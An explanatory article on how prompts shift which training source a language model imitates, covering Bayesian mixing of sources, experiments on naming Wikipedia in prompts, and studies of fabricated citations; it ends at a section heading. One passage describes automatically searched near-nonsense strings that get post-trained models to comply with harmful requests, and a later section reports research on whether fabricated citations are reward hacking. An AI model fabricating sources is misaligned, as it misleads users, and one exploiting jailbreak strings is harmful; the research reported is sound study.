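# How a prompt steers a language model toward one source in its training text

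## Why a prompt changes which source a model imitates

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words before it. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers make a language model by adjusting the parameters (internal settings) of a neural network until it predicts a very large body of writing well. Most of that writing comes from the internet. It includes encyclopaedia articles, news, scientific papers, forum threads, product reviews and fiction, each with its own typical content and style.

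A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer. The model learned to continue an encyclopaedia article in one way and a forum thread in another, so a prompt that resembles one kind of writing makes the output more likely to resemble it too. Users take advantage of this when they ask for an answer "according to Wikipedia", tell the model that it is a physicist, or open with a sentence in a particular author's style.

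Naming a source in a prompt may make the output resemble that source in substance, with its facts, opinions and rate of error. Or the output may only sound the way people expect the source to sound, repeating the same mistakes as before in a more scholarly tone. Both outcomes are compatible with how models learn, for reasons that depend on what training rewards.

### Next-token prediction

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), a rule that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next.

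Next-token prediction training fits this rule to a corpus, the body of text the model learns from. The procedure feeds the network the beginning of a document and computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The procedure then changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

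The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose that 70% of documents with a certain opening continue with one word and 30% with another. The best forecast is then 0.7 and 0.3, and a network that gave all the probability to the more common word would incur a very large penalty in the other 30% of cases. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a continuation is true, so when a popular error is the usual continuation, the best forecast gives that error the highest probability.

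To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In statistics, *conditioning* means predicting what comes next given the text that has already appeared, and a prompt is one way to condition a model.

For a few models, the amount of each kind of writing in the training corpus is public. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, reproduces the figures for OLMo 2, an openly documented model family. Its corpus contains 3.71 trillion tokens of web pages, 58.6 billion of academic papers and 12.2 billion of mathematical web pages, or about 63 tokens of general web text for each token of academic writing. The web pages include thousands of different sources, where a source is any part of the corpus with its own habits, such as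 a site, a publication, an author, a group of people or a period.

### Base models and post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in the corpus, so it continues whatever text it is given. If the prompt is a question, an answer and a second question are both plausible continuations, since many documents are lists of questions.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which is further training on instructions, conversations and rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for a successor to OLMo 2. The base model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and finally on long documents. In post-training, the model learns first from worked examples of good replies, then from pairs of better and worse replies, and finally by reinforcement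 learning, in which an automatic procedure scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For the largest model, base training took about 47 days on the team's cluster and post-training took about 9.

Present-day base models are trained on more than ordinary web text, so the line between a base model and a post-trained one is less clear than the names suggest. For example, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage. Their base model was therefore trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training began.

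A prompt alone can get assistant-like behaviour from a base model, which has had no post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, in which the developer puts sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request (one team used fourteen) and lets the model continue the pattern. The model is still only predicting text, and the samples make a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Post-training changes the model's parameters so that a helpful assistant character becomes the default. After that, the model's probabilities are no longer straightforward predictions about the corpus, because they also reflect which outputs were rewarded.

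It is still unclear how far a model keeps acting as a predictor after post-training, and there is little direct evidence. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports one test on a post-trained model from Alibaba. The experimenters trained it further on synthetic documents stating that "Qwen3" believes some false claim. A pure predictor of what Qwen3 would write should then answer as though the claim were true. The model did so to a moderate degree for harmless claims and much less for claims that could hurt the user. Putting the statement in the prompt instead had no effect. The reasoning that follows therefore applies best to base models, and for a chat assistant it is a hypothesis to check case by case.

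### The sum over sources

Suppose that the corpus mixes several sources and that the documents carry no labels. To predict the next token well, a model has to do two things together: work out which source the text probably comes from, and predict how each source would go on. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this down for a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit, the discussion site:

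P(next token | text so far) = sum over sources of [ P(next token | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far) ]

The factor P(source | text so far) is the share that each source gets, and the shares add up to 1. Whoever writes the text controls them. A few sentences in the style of Reddit, as Castillo and colleagues point out, can shift the share toward Reddit and leave the model in a "Reddit mode". (If developers instead attach the source to each document as a label during training, the model can read the source off and need not guess it.)

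The shares change by Bayes' rule. Before any text has appeared, the odds between two sources depend on how common each is in the corpus. The observed text multiplies those odds by how many times more likely it is in the first source than in the second.

Suppose a corpus has only two sources, an encyclopaedia with a starting share of 0.2 and a forum with a starting share of 0.8. On a certain question, the encyclopaedia gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 and the forum with probability 0.4. If the question is equally common in both sources, a model given only the question answers correctly with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

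Now the user puts an opening before the question, such as a formal definition, that is 20 times likelier in the encyclopaedia than on the forum. The odds of encyclopaedia to forum rise from 1:4 to 20:4, or 5:1, so the encyclopaedia's share is 0.83. The probability of a correct answer rises to 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.4, or about 82%. If the user then adds a chatty sentence that is 10 times likelier on the forum, the odds fall to 1:2, the encyclopaedia's share to 0.33, and the probability of a correct answer to about 57%.

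| Text so far | Odds, encyclopaedia to forum | Encyclopaedia's share | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 50% |
| With the formal opening | 5 to 1 | 0.83 | 82% |
| With the chatty sentence as well | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | 57% |

The model had the same parameters, and so the same stored facts, in every row. Only the weighting of sources changed. One careless sentence undid most of the gain, even though it was neither false nor an instruction.

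The example also has a ceiling. However strong the opening, accuracy cannot pass 90%, because that is how often the encyclopaedia is right. A second opening as strong as the first would lift the share from 0.83 to 0.99 and accuracy only from 82% to 89.5%. (The multiplication assumes that, within each source, one passage tells us nothing about the chance of meeting the other. Real passages overlap in what they give away, so stacking up near-synonyms of the same cue should buy less than this.)

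A phrase is evidence for the encyclopaedia only if it is more frequent there than elsewhere, and the ratio of the two frequencies determines how strong the evidence is. This holds whether or not the phrase mentions the encyclopaedia. Encyclopaedia articles seldom name the publication they appear in, while people arguing on a forum name it freely. A prompt that names a source could therefore, in principle, make the model more likely to imitate people who talk about that source.

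The model's own output also affects which source it imitates. Each sampled token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so if an answer happens to begin in a chatty tone, the forum's share rises for the rest of it. A long answer therefore tends to settle on one source, and a second run of the same prompt may settle on another.

### What the formula describes

The sum describes how a good predictor behaves rather than any known mechanism inside it. The model stores no list of sources with their shares, and training doesn't require one, because any internal process that produces probabilities close to the sum will earn a low penalty.

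Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described this behaviour early, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, after trial and error with GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They observed that GPT-3's output covers the ways any person might continue a prompt, rather than the ways one particular person might, and compared it to a "superposition of authors". They advised writing prompts that are inconsistent with unwanted continuations, which is a stronger requirement than being consistent with the wanted one.

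One test case was translation. After the words "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, GPT-3 would often continue with more French, or with a row of blanks as if for a pupil to fill in. Either could reasonably follow the prompt in some document. Putting "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line leaves few plausible continuations other than a translation. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, this layout raised the result for the larger of two GPT-3 versions from 18.7 to 33.3 without any worked examples. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

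Reynolds and McDonell concluded that prompts mostly locate an ability the model already has. Their evidence is suggestive but thin. It covers one task and two models, and on the smaller model, ten examples in the original format still beat the bare layout. The original GPT-3 paper had also reported a score of 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, but Reynolds and McDonell could not try to reproduce it because their access was limited.

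Andreas examined whether anything inside a network corresponds to the author of a text. He set up a collection of true-or-false statements and three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each, with one author per document, and trained a small network of an older design on them without indicating who wrote each document.

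The corpus as a whole contradicts itself, but the network still produced coherent documents, of which 31% fitted a type-A author, 33% a type-B author, and 36% only a type-O author. Andreas also fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token of a document, and it identified the author's type correctly 98% of the time. That is about the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement and the two sets are equal in size and share no statements. In one document in sixteen, a type-O author will by chance draw all of the first five statements from the same set, which makes them indistinguishable from a type-A or type-B author's.

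He also set the network's starting state to the average state for type-A documents, and 89% of its output was then type A. So the information about the author in the network's state steered its output.

That example is a toy, and its authors differ far more sharply than real ones do. Andreas acknowledges that real models infer such things much less cleanly, and that the experiments he surveys find only narrow parts of an author's state. In one of them, researchers trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single internal unit that distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low controlled whether the network wrote positive or negative reviews. A reviewer's attitude to a product is very different from the identity of a website, but in both cases the network comes to represent an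 unlabelled property that helps it predict text.

Andreas concluded that if a model's training text comes from authors who contradict one another, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any statement. On this view, only the authors it imitates in a given text have beliefs.

The best-known terms for this way of thinking come from "Simulators", an essay posted online in 2022 under the pseudonym janus. Janus called the model a *simulator* and the characters in its output *simulacra*, comparing the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that move according to those laws. On this view, the question "does the model know this fact?" is ill-formed until one specifies which character is answering. Marks and colleagues name both Andreas and janus as forerunners of their own account of chat assistants, but are unsure how complete that account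 is.

### Prompts unlike anything in the corpus

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* criticizes the word "simulator" partly for being imprecise. For example, a prompt might begin with the dateline "NEW YORK" and go on to say that someone saw the politician John McCain bartending at a seedy nightclub. The continuation reflects a spread of probability over every author and newspaper that might have printed such a sentence, rather than a single simulated world. Based on some quick sampling, the essay estimates that an OpenAI model of the time assigned about 90% probability to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Even if the model assigned all its probability to that newspaper, it would presumably still spread it across different writers and years.

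A commenter replied that the simulator idea had always meant this, a distribution over possible worlds that narrows as the prompt supplies information. The critic agreed that janus meant this, but maintained that most people don't use the word "simulator" that way. They disagree mostly about terms, and both would accept the sum over sources.

The critic's other objection is stronger. Training penalises bad predictions on text from the corpus and barely constrains anything else. Suppose we alter a model so that at every step it gives 1% probability to a made-up token that never occurs in the corpus. On real text, this raises the penalty by only about 0.01 per token. But a 1,000-token sample from the altered model will contain the made-up token with probability 0.99996. Since no training document contains that token, the model could produce anything after it without changing its score on the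 corpus.

A prompt of gibberish is extremely improbable in both the encyclopaedia and the forum. Bayes' rule still assigns each source a share of the probability, based on the ratio of two tiny numbers, but training has rarely corrected the model's estimate of that ratio. An unfamiliar prompt may therefore not select any source, and the model's behaviour may instead be an accident of the network's design and training history.

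Researchers have used automatic search to find strings of near-nonsense that, when added to a harmful request, get a post-trained model to comply. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string is evidence of a more compliant character, and suggest that it exploits something like a bug. The search looks for strings that make the reply open with a phrase of agreement. After that opening, ordinary conditioning makes compliance the likely continuation.

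The objection probably matters little for a prompt in ordinary prose, because such prompts resemble text on which training did impose a penalty.

But almost no useful prompts appear word for word in the corpus, so even there the model is extrapolating, and the penalty alone cannot guarantee that it extrapolates by source. The critic recommended building a rough working picture from experiments. For prompts that name a source, that means measuring whether the output moves toward the source's real text.

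### Predicting a writer can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to imitate text need not be limited to the ability of its writers, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. He imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Someone can write an entry by choosing 89 and 97, multiplying them, and putting 8,633 in front. A predictor that has seen only 8,633 must find its factors before it can give a high probability to 89. For large primes no known method is fast enough, and Yudkowsky does not claim that models can do it, only that training would reward a model for getting closer.

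Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. Researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper report what they observed, but a model has to predict those results. People may also spend days on a text that the model must predict one token at a time. Being able to predict exactly which mistakes a person will make, and imitate them, doesn't necessarily make a model as error-prone as that person.

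Yudkowsky called it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters replied that the comparison does not hold as stated, because a task can have an unreachable optimum without any real system getting near it. The prediction task also does not determine what kind of thing the trained network is. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly criticizes confusing the level at which training operates with the level at which the network works. A narrower claim survived the discussion and looks sound: training rewards better prediction even beyond human ability, so the skill of the people who wrote the corpus does not limit what the model computes.

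The extra ability may not show in the output. In the two-source example, a network that could work out the right answer every time would still predict the forum poorly if it gave that answer more than 40% of the time. When the prompt strongly indicates the forum, the network's best prediction is the forum's usual mistake.

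## Asking for an answer "according to Wikipedia"

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, found that naming Wikipedia in a prompt made language models quote it more, usually by a few percentage points, but had much less effect on whether their answers were right. They added a sentence such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to thousands of questions and measured how much of each reply matched Wikipedia word for word. The models could not search the web or read any document, so whatever they quoted came from their parameters.

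### How QUIP-Score works

Their measure is called QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. It takes every overlapping string of 25 characters in a reply (about five words each) and gives the share of those strings that occur verbatim anywhere in a chosen corpus:

QUIP(reply; corpus) = 25-character strings in the reply that occur in the corpus ÷ all 25-character strings in the reply

The score for a set of questions is the average over the replies. For Wikipedia, the team used a March 2020 copy from the Pile, a public training corpus. An ordinary lookup table of every such string in Wikipedia would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so they used a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records only whether a string is present and occasionally reports an absent string as present.

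A reply of 200 characters contains 176 of these strings. A reply that copies a Wikipedia passage exactly scores 100%. Changing one letter in the middle stops the 25 strings that contain it from matching, which lowers the score to 86%. A paraphrase that changes one letter in every 25 will normally score about zero, even if it is faithful to the article. Differences in capitals and spacing also count as mismatches, so Weller and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on quotation.

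To get baselines, they scored 1,000 random documents each from Wikipedia and from the Pile as a whole. The Wikipedia documents averaged 99.9%, missing 100% only because one was shorter than 25 characters. The Pile documents averaged about 17%. Ordinary English shares many names and stock phrases with Wikipedia, so a score in the teens doesn't indicate that a text depends especially on Wikipedia.

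The team also checked whether replies that quote more contain fewer hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact. They sorted replies into four bands by QUIP-Score and read 50 from each band:

| QUIP-Score of the reply | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25% | 20% |
| 25 to 50% | 22% |
| 50 to 75% | 12% |
| 75 to 100% | 6% |

This is a difference between ten bad replies and three, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern also doesn't show that quoting prevents errors, because models quote more and answer better on subjects that come up often in their training text, and that alone could explain the whole pattern.

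### What ChatGPT did

The questions came from four collections. Natural Questions contains real Google searches with short answers, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that take two steps to answer. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and calls for long answers. On the three short-answer collections, ChatGPT answered first and then explained its answer, and QUIP-Score was computed on the explanation. For accuracy on Natural Questions, a short answer counts as correct if it exactly matches a reference answer.

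| Sentence added to the Natural Questions item | QUIP-Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| "Respond without using any information from Wikipedia in your response." | 32.0 | 32.0 |
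| "Respond by using information from Github in your response." | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 | 31.6 |

The sentence that produced the most quotation raised QUIP-Score by 4.2 points, about a sixteenth of the gap between ChatGPT's default score and the score of a reply made up entirely of quotation. It raised accuracy by one point, but on TriviaQA it lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 76.6%. The shorter "Answer according to Wikipedia" produced less quotation but the best accuracy on all three short-answer collections.

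Naming Reddit changed the wording more than naming Wikipedia did, and in the opposite direction. QUIP-Score differs by 10.5 points between the best Wikipedia prompt and the Reddit prompt, but accuracy differs by only 2.3. Accuracy should have differed more if the name had made ChatGPT draw on a careless source instead of a careful one. ChatGPT gave its answer before writing the explanation, so nothing it quoted in the explanation could help it answer correctly, which may partly explain the small difference in accuracy.

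The Reddit prompt made the replies less like Wikipedia, apparently without making them more like Reddit. Weller and colleagues did not build a QUIP-Score for Reddit, but ELI5 allows a rough check because Reddit users wrote its reference answers. Overlap with those answers (measured by ROUGE-L, which rewards shared words in the same order) was 22.7 with no added sentence and 22.2 with the Reddit prompt. Although overlap with one particular answer is a crude measure of resemblance to a whole site, the result does not support the idea that naming Reddit made the model draw on text from Reddit.

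The request for "a direct quote" did worst. Accuracy fell by more than five points on Natural Questions and from 77.8% to 70.1% on TriviaQA, while quotation on Natural Questions rose by only one point. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to the scoring, since exact matching gives no credit for a right answer inside a longer sentence.

### Other models and other corpora

For the other models, Weller and colleagues used only the sentence that had made ChatGPT quote the most. Text-Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, gained more than ChatGPT had. Its QUIP-Score on Natural Questions rose from 38.7 to 44.4 and its accuracy from 24.3% to 29.3%. They ran GPT-4 only on ELI5 because of the cost, and its QUIP-Score rose from 21.0 to 24.7.

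A later test found a weaker effect. In *Verifiable by Design*, which shares three authors with the first paper, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tried the same sentence on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. QUIP-Score rose from 34.9 to 36.2 on Natural Questions and from 26.8 to 28.0 on ELI5, where the replies also became about a quarter longer. The researchers then dropped the sentence, sampled 32 replies to each Natural Questions item and kept the one with the highest score, which brought the average to 50.4. The model could already produce replies that quoted far more, and the prompt did little to make such replies more likely.

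Weller and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT experiment with two specialist corpora. On questions about biomedical abstracts, naming PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised overlap with PubMed from 54.1 to 59.6 and accuracy from 48.2% to 49.6%. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, both measures rose by less than a point.

The other corpus was the US tax code. ChatGPT had to decide whether a stated conclusion followed from the facts of a tax case. Naming the code in the prompt tripled the amount of statutory language in ChatGPT's explanations, raising the QUIP-Score from 4.4 to 13.3. Accuracy rose from 52% to 55%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

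Only the larger models from OpenAI and in Google's FLAN-T5 family quoted clearly more with the added sentence than without it. OpenAI's smaller models quoted less with it, and the smaller FLAN-T5 models quoted about the same amount either way.

The team also counted how often the question's subject and its answer appear in the same passage of the Pile. QUIP-Score rose with that count, and it rose faster when the prompt named Wikipedia. As in the two-source example, a prompt can make the model more likely to draw on a source, but it can't supply text that the model never retained. Naming Wikipedia therefore helps least on obscure subjects, which may be the ones users most need help with.

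### Why the name has any effect

It is not obvious why naming Wikipedia in a prompt should steer a model toward Wikipedia's text. People write "according to Wikipedia" when they cite the encyclopaedia, often on forums, so in the sum over sources the phrase should favour forums over Wikipedia itself.

Suppose the phrase is four times as common on the forum as in the encyclopaedia in the earlier two-source example, where the encyclopaedia is right 90% of the time and the forum 40%. Adding the phrase to the prompt would lower the odds of encyclopaedia to forum from 1:4 to 1:16 and the encyclopaedia's share to 0.06. The chance of a correct answer would fall from 50% to 43%, even though the phrase names the more accurate source.

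That calculation assumes that forum writers who cite Wikipedia are no more accurate than the rest. If they are right 70% of the time, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.7, or about 71%. The phrase is harmless if they are right at least about 47.5% of the time, which is only a little above the forum's average. Forum writers also often paste in or paraphrase the article after citing it, so a good predictor could learn to predict encyclopaedia text after the phrase even while classifying the document as a forum thread.

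This explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that the name should also affect a model trained only to predict text. Weller and colleagues compared an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, adapted for next-token prediction, with FLAN-T5, a model of the same size that Google trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. The T5 model quoted Wikipedia about as much with the added sentence as without it, while FLAN-T5 roughly doubled its score, from 14.9 to 30.6 on ELI5. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from following instructions.

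This comparison covers only two models and has confounds. On ELI5, T5 gave nonsense or fewer than five words until the researchers put "Answer:" at the end of the prompt, so its failure to respond to the added sentence may reflect a general inability to answer questions. FLAN-T5's replies without the sentence were very terse. When explaining which of two magazines is based in more countries, it wrote only that *Adventist World* is based in many countries. With the sentence, it added that the magazine is a monthly published by the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The overlap between FLAN-T5's replies and the Reddit answers on ELI5 also rose by about half, which suggests that the sentence made its replies fuller in general as well as closer to Wikipedia.

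ChatGPT's QUIP-Score on Natural Questions was 35.3 when the prompt asked it to respond using information from Wikipedia and 32.0 when the prompt asked it not to use any. Both prompts contain the word "Wikipedia", so ChatGPT evidently responded to the meaning of the instruction and not only to the name. But the instruction not to use Wikipedia lowered the score only slightly from its default of 32.8.

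A chat model given this instruction might draw on memorised passages of Wikipedia, or it might write general encyclopaedic prose that happens to share many short strings with Wikipedia. The researchers read the replies that scored between 25% and 50% and judged that 84% of them consisted mostly of quoted text, which is some evidence of real quotation. Scores in the thirties therefore do not come only from stock phrases, but nobody has separated the two effects for the four points that the prompt adds.

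Instead of naming a source, a prompt can reproduce some of its text for the model to continue. Zhang, Marone and colleagues gave the base model Llama-2-7B the first 32 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 128. A real Wikipedia opening should be far stronger evidence that the text comes from Wikipedia than any mention of the name, yet only 25.7% of the strings in the continuations occurred in Wikipedia. Further training on 20,000 Wikipedia passages raised this to 29.1%.

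These scores come from a different task and can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's. They do show that a model can write in the style of Wikipedia, when Wikipedia is by far the most likely source, and still reproduce little of it exactly. A low QUIP-Score is therefore weak evidence that a prompt failed to select the source. The model may be drawing on the right source without having memorized its sentences.

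Developers can train a model to quote more. Zhang, Marone and colleagues did this with a method called Quote-Tuning. They sampled several replies to each question, paired one that quoted more from Wikipedia with one of similar length that quoted less, and trained the model to prefer the first. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on Natural Questions rose from 34.9 to 54.5, while the length of its replies barely changed. When asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in the NBA, the original model named LeBron James, while the tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in wording largely taken from Wikipedia.

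The training rewarded only quotation, but accuracy also improved more generally. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on tests of general ability fell by one or two points at most.

### Invented quotations and citations

An answer can match Wikipedia's text and still be wrong. One TriviaQA question asks what "only you can" do according to Smokey the Bear, the mascot of a campaign against forest fires. With the Wikipedia prompt, an instruction-tuned version of the model GPT-J answered "Only you can remember" and explained what human memory is. This explanation had nothing to do with forest fires, but it overlapped with Wikipedia more than the one the model gave without the prompt.

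A model also can't verify where its words came from, because training adjusts the same parameters on every document and the model's sentences carry no record of their sources. QUIP-Score shows that a string occurs in Wikipedia, but not that the model learned it there, since the same string may occur on many other sites, some of which copy Wikipedia.

Research on whether models can report their sources mostly concerns text that the user supplies. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests such reports by removing a piece of information from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Removing Wikipedia from a trained model is harder. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studied how a model reports whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from its own knowledge, and found that altering internal values the model had computed while reading the question and answer could change the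 report. The model therefore keeps some trace of that distinction, but distinguishing a document in the prompt from the model's own knowledge is much easier than distinguishing one website from another within that knowledge.

A model's stated confidence does little to distinguish fabricated citations from correct ones. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models to cite the relevant articles of the European Union's data protection law and its Saudi counterpart, and to state their confidence. The fabricated citations had an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for correct responses. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 concerned the Saudi law. When a question about that law did have an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was being off by one, which looks plausible to a reader who doesn't check the statute.

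Current models can reproduce some famous texts nearly word for word. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of 30 well-known riddles almost verbatim. GPT-5.4 and several others completed 27% to 30%, and Qwen3.5, a large model, completed 3% but closely paraphrased many more. Riddles like these are short and appear all over the web. Most passages a user might want quoted are much rarer, so models probably reproduce them less accurately.

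References to scientific papers are a harder test, since every detail has to be right. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published medical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models without web search to supply it in full. A program looked up each title in four bibliographic indexes and counted the reference as fabricated if it found no such paper.

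Across all the models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail checked. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of fully correct responses, 54.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of fabrication, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

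References to real papers were often wrong as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a real paper with a working identifier in roughly 77% of responses, about as often as Opus 4.6, but listed their authors correctly only 28.7% of the time. Across the models, the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. One model gave the exact title of a study on heart disease with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. A predictor would produce such references if it had learned their form thoroughly but their content only in part, because each piece is likely given the pieces before it, even though the complete reference doesn't exist.

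Topaz and colleagues explicitly asked for complete references, and most of their passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, so the rates in everyday use could differ. But invented references do get into print. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

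Popularity matters here, as it did for quoting Wikipedia. The same work describes an experiment in which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for machine-learning papers. About a third of the suggestions did not exist, and the real ones had a median of 1,326 more citations than the references the human authors chose. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews similar findings, including that GPT-3.5's references in economics became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

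The contrast between T5 and FLAN-T5 has a parallel in requests for citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. Some prompts asked for citations. The request sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models. It slightly reduced fabrication in the three original base models but increased it in a fourth, added later. In the first set of twelve models, the effect of the request differed by 47.8 percentage points between base and post-trained models. Over all the prompts, fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

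Those rates are higher than a typical user would see, because a third of the questions had no correct citation and another third had only obscure ones. The judge, a language model with web search, also tended to count real works as fabricated when its search deteriorated during the study. Naboulsi suspected that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist, but concluded that the study could not prove this. A model that was only following the request for sources, and had none to give, would behave the same way. This simpler explanation also fits the Wikipedia experiments, in which post-trained models reacted to the request much more than they had the knowledge to fulfil it.

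### Giving the model the source text

A system can instead fetch the relevant text and put it in the prompt, so the model need not recall it from training. Developers call this retrieval, and web search in a chat product is a form of it. The best published retrieval system that Weller and colleagues listed for Natural Questions in 2023 scored 60.4% accuracy, while none of their prompts got ChatGPT above 34.8%. The retrieval system was a different model, trained for the task, so not all of the gap is due to retrieval.

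*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without web search on deliberately hard questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The models had to cite a source for their factual claims, and an automatic judge looked up and read the sources. For programming, it checked whether the code used packages and functions that exist. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning in 53.8%. With search, the rates were 30.2% and 38.2%.

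The judge recorded separately whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On questions about research papers, the failure rates were:

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% |
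| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references, but it left many claims that the cited paper didn't support. One likely reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. On the legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2, whose hallucination rate was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it. The judge agreed with human readers on about 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so small differences in these numbers may not be meaningful.

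Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about real but obscure papers and artworks, and about ones they had made up. Models declined to answer more often about the invented items than the obscure ones. The researchers' explanation is that the training text contains a little information about an obscure paper, enough to encourage a guess but too little to get it right. For questions about obscure items, naming a source also adds the least, and access to the document should help the most.

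Errors can also persist within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. Once an invented paper is in the conversation, the model continues the text as if the paper existed.

Even when the right passage is in the prompt, the model's quotation may not support its whole claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the wording of each quotation against the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

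Most of the models attached an exact quotation to over 90% of their claims, far more than prompting from memory has achieved. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model in the study, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%. Usually the quotation covered only part of a sentence. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the claims had a basis in the text, but the model had quoted too little of it. A reader can find the missing support in the guideline, whereas a quotation from memory comes with no document to check.

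## Web addresses as source labels during training

Naming Wikipedia in a prompt has only a modest effect, probably in part because people write "according to Wikipedia" mostly on other sites. Developers can avoid this problem by putting a source label, such as a web address, at the top of each document during training. The label then appears above text from that source and almost nowhere else. Starting a prompt with that label therefore gives the model much better evidence about which source to imitate than mentioning the source's name does.

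A web address can be strong evidence of a text's source, as a rough calculation shows. English Wikipedia supplied 0.256% of the documents in the web corpus used in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), so before any text appears, the odds of Wikipedia are about 1 to 390. Suppose every Wikipedia page begins with a line containing Wikipedia's address, and so does one in 100,000 other pages. Seeing that line multiplies the odds by 100,000, which raises the probability of Wikipedia to 99.6%. The formal opening in the earlier two-source example was only 20 times more likely in the encyclopaedia, so it would take about four independent cues of that strength to match the address line.

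### Control codes and preference tags

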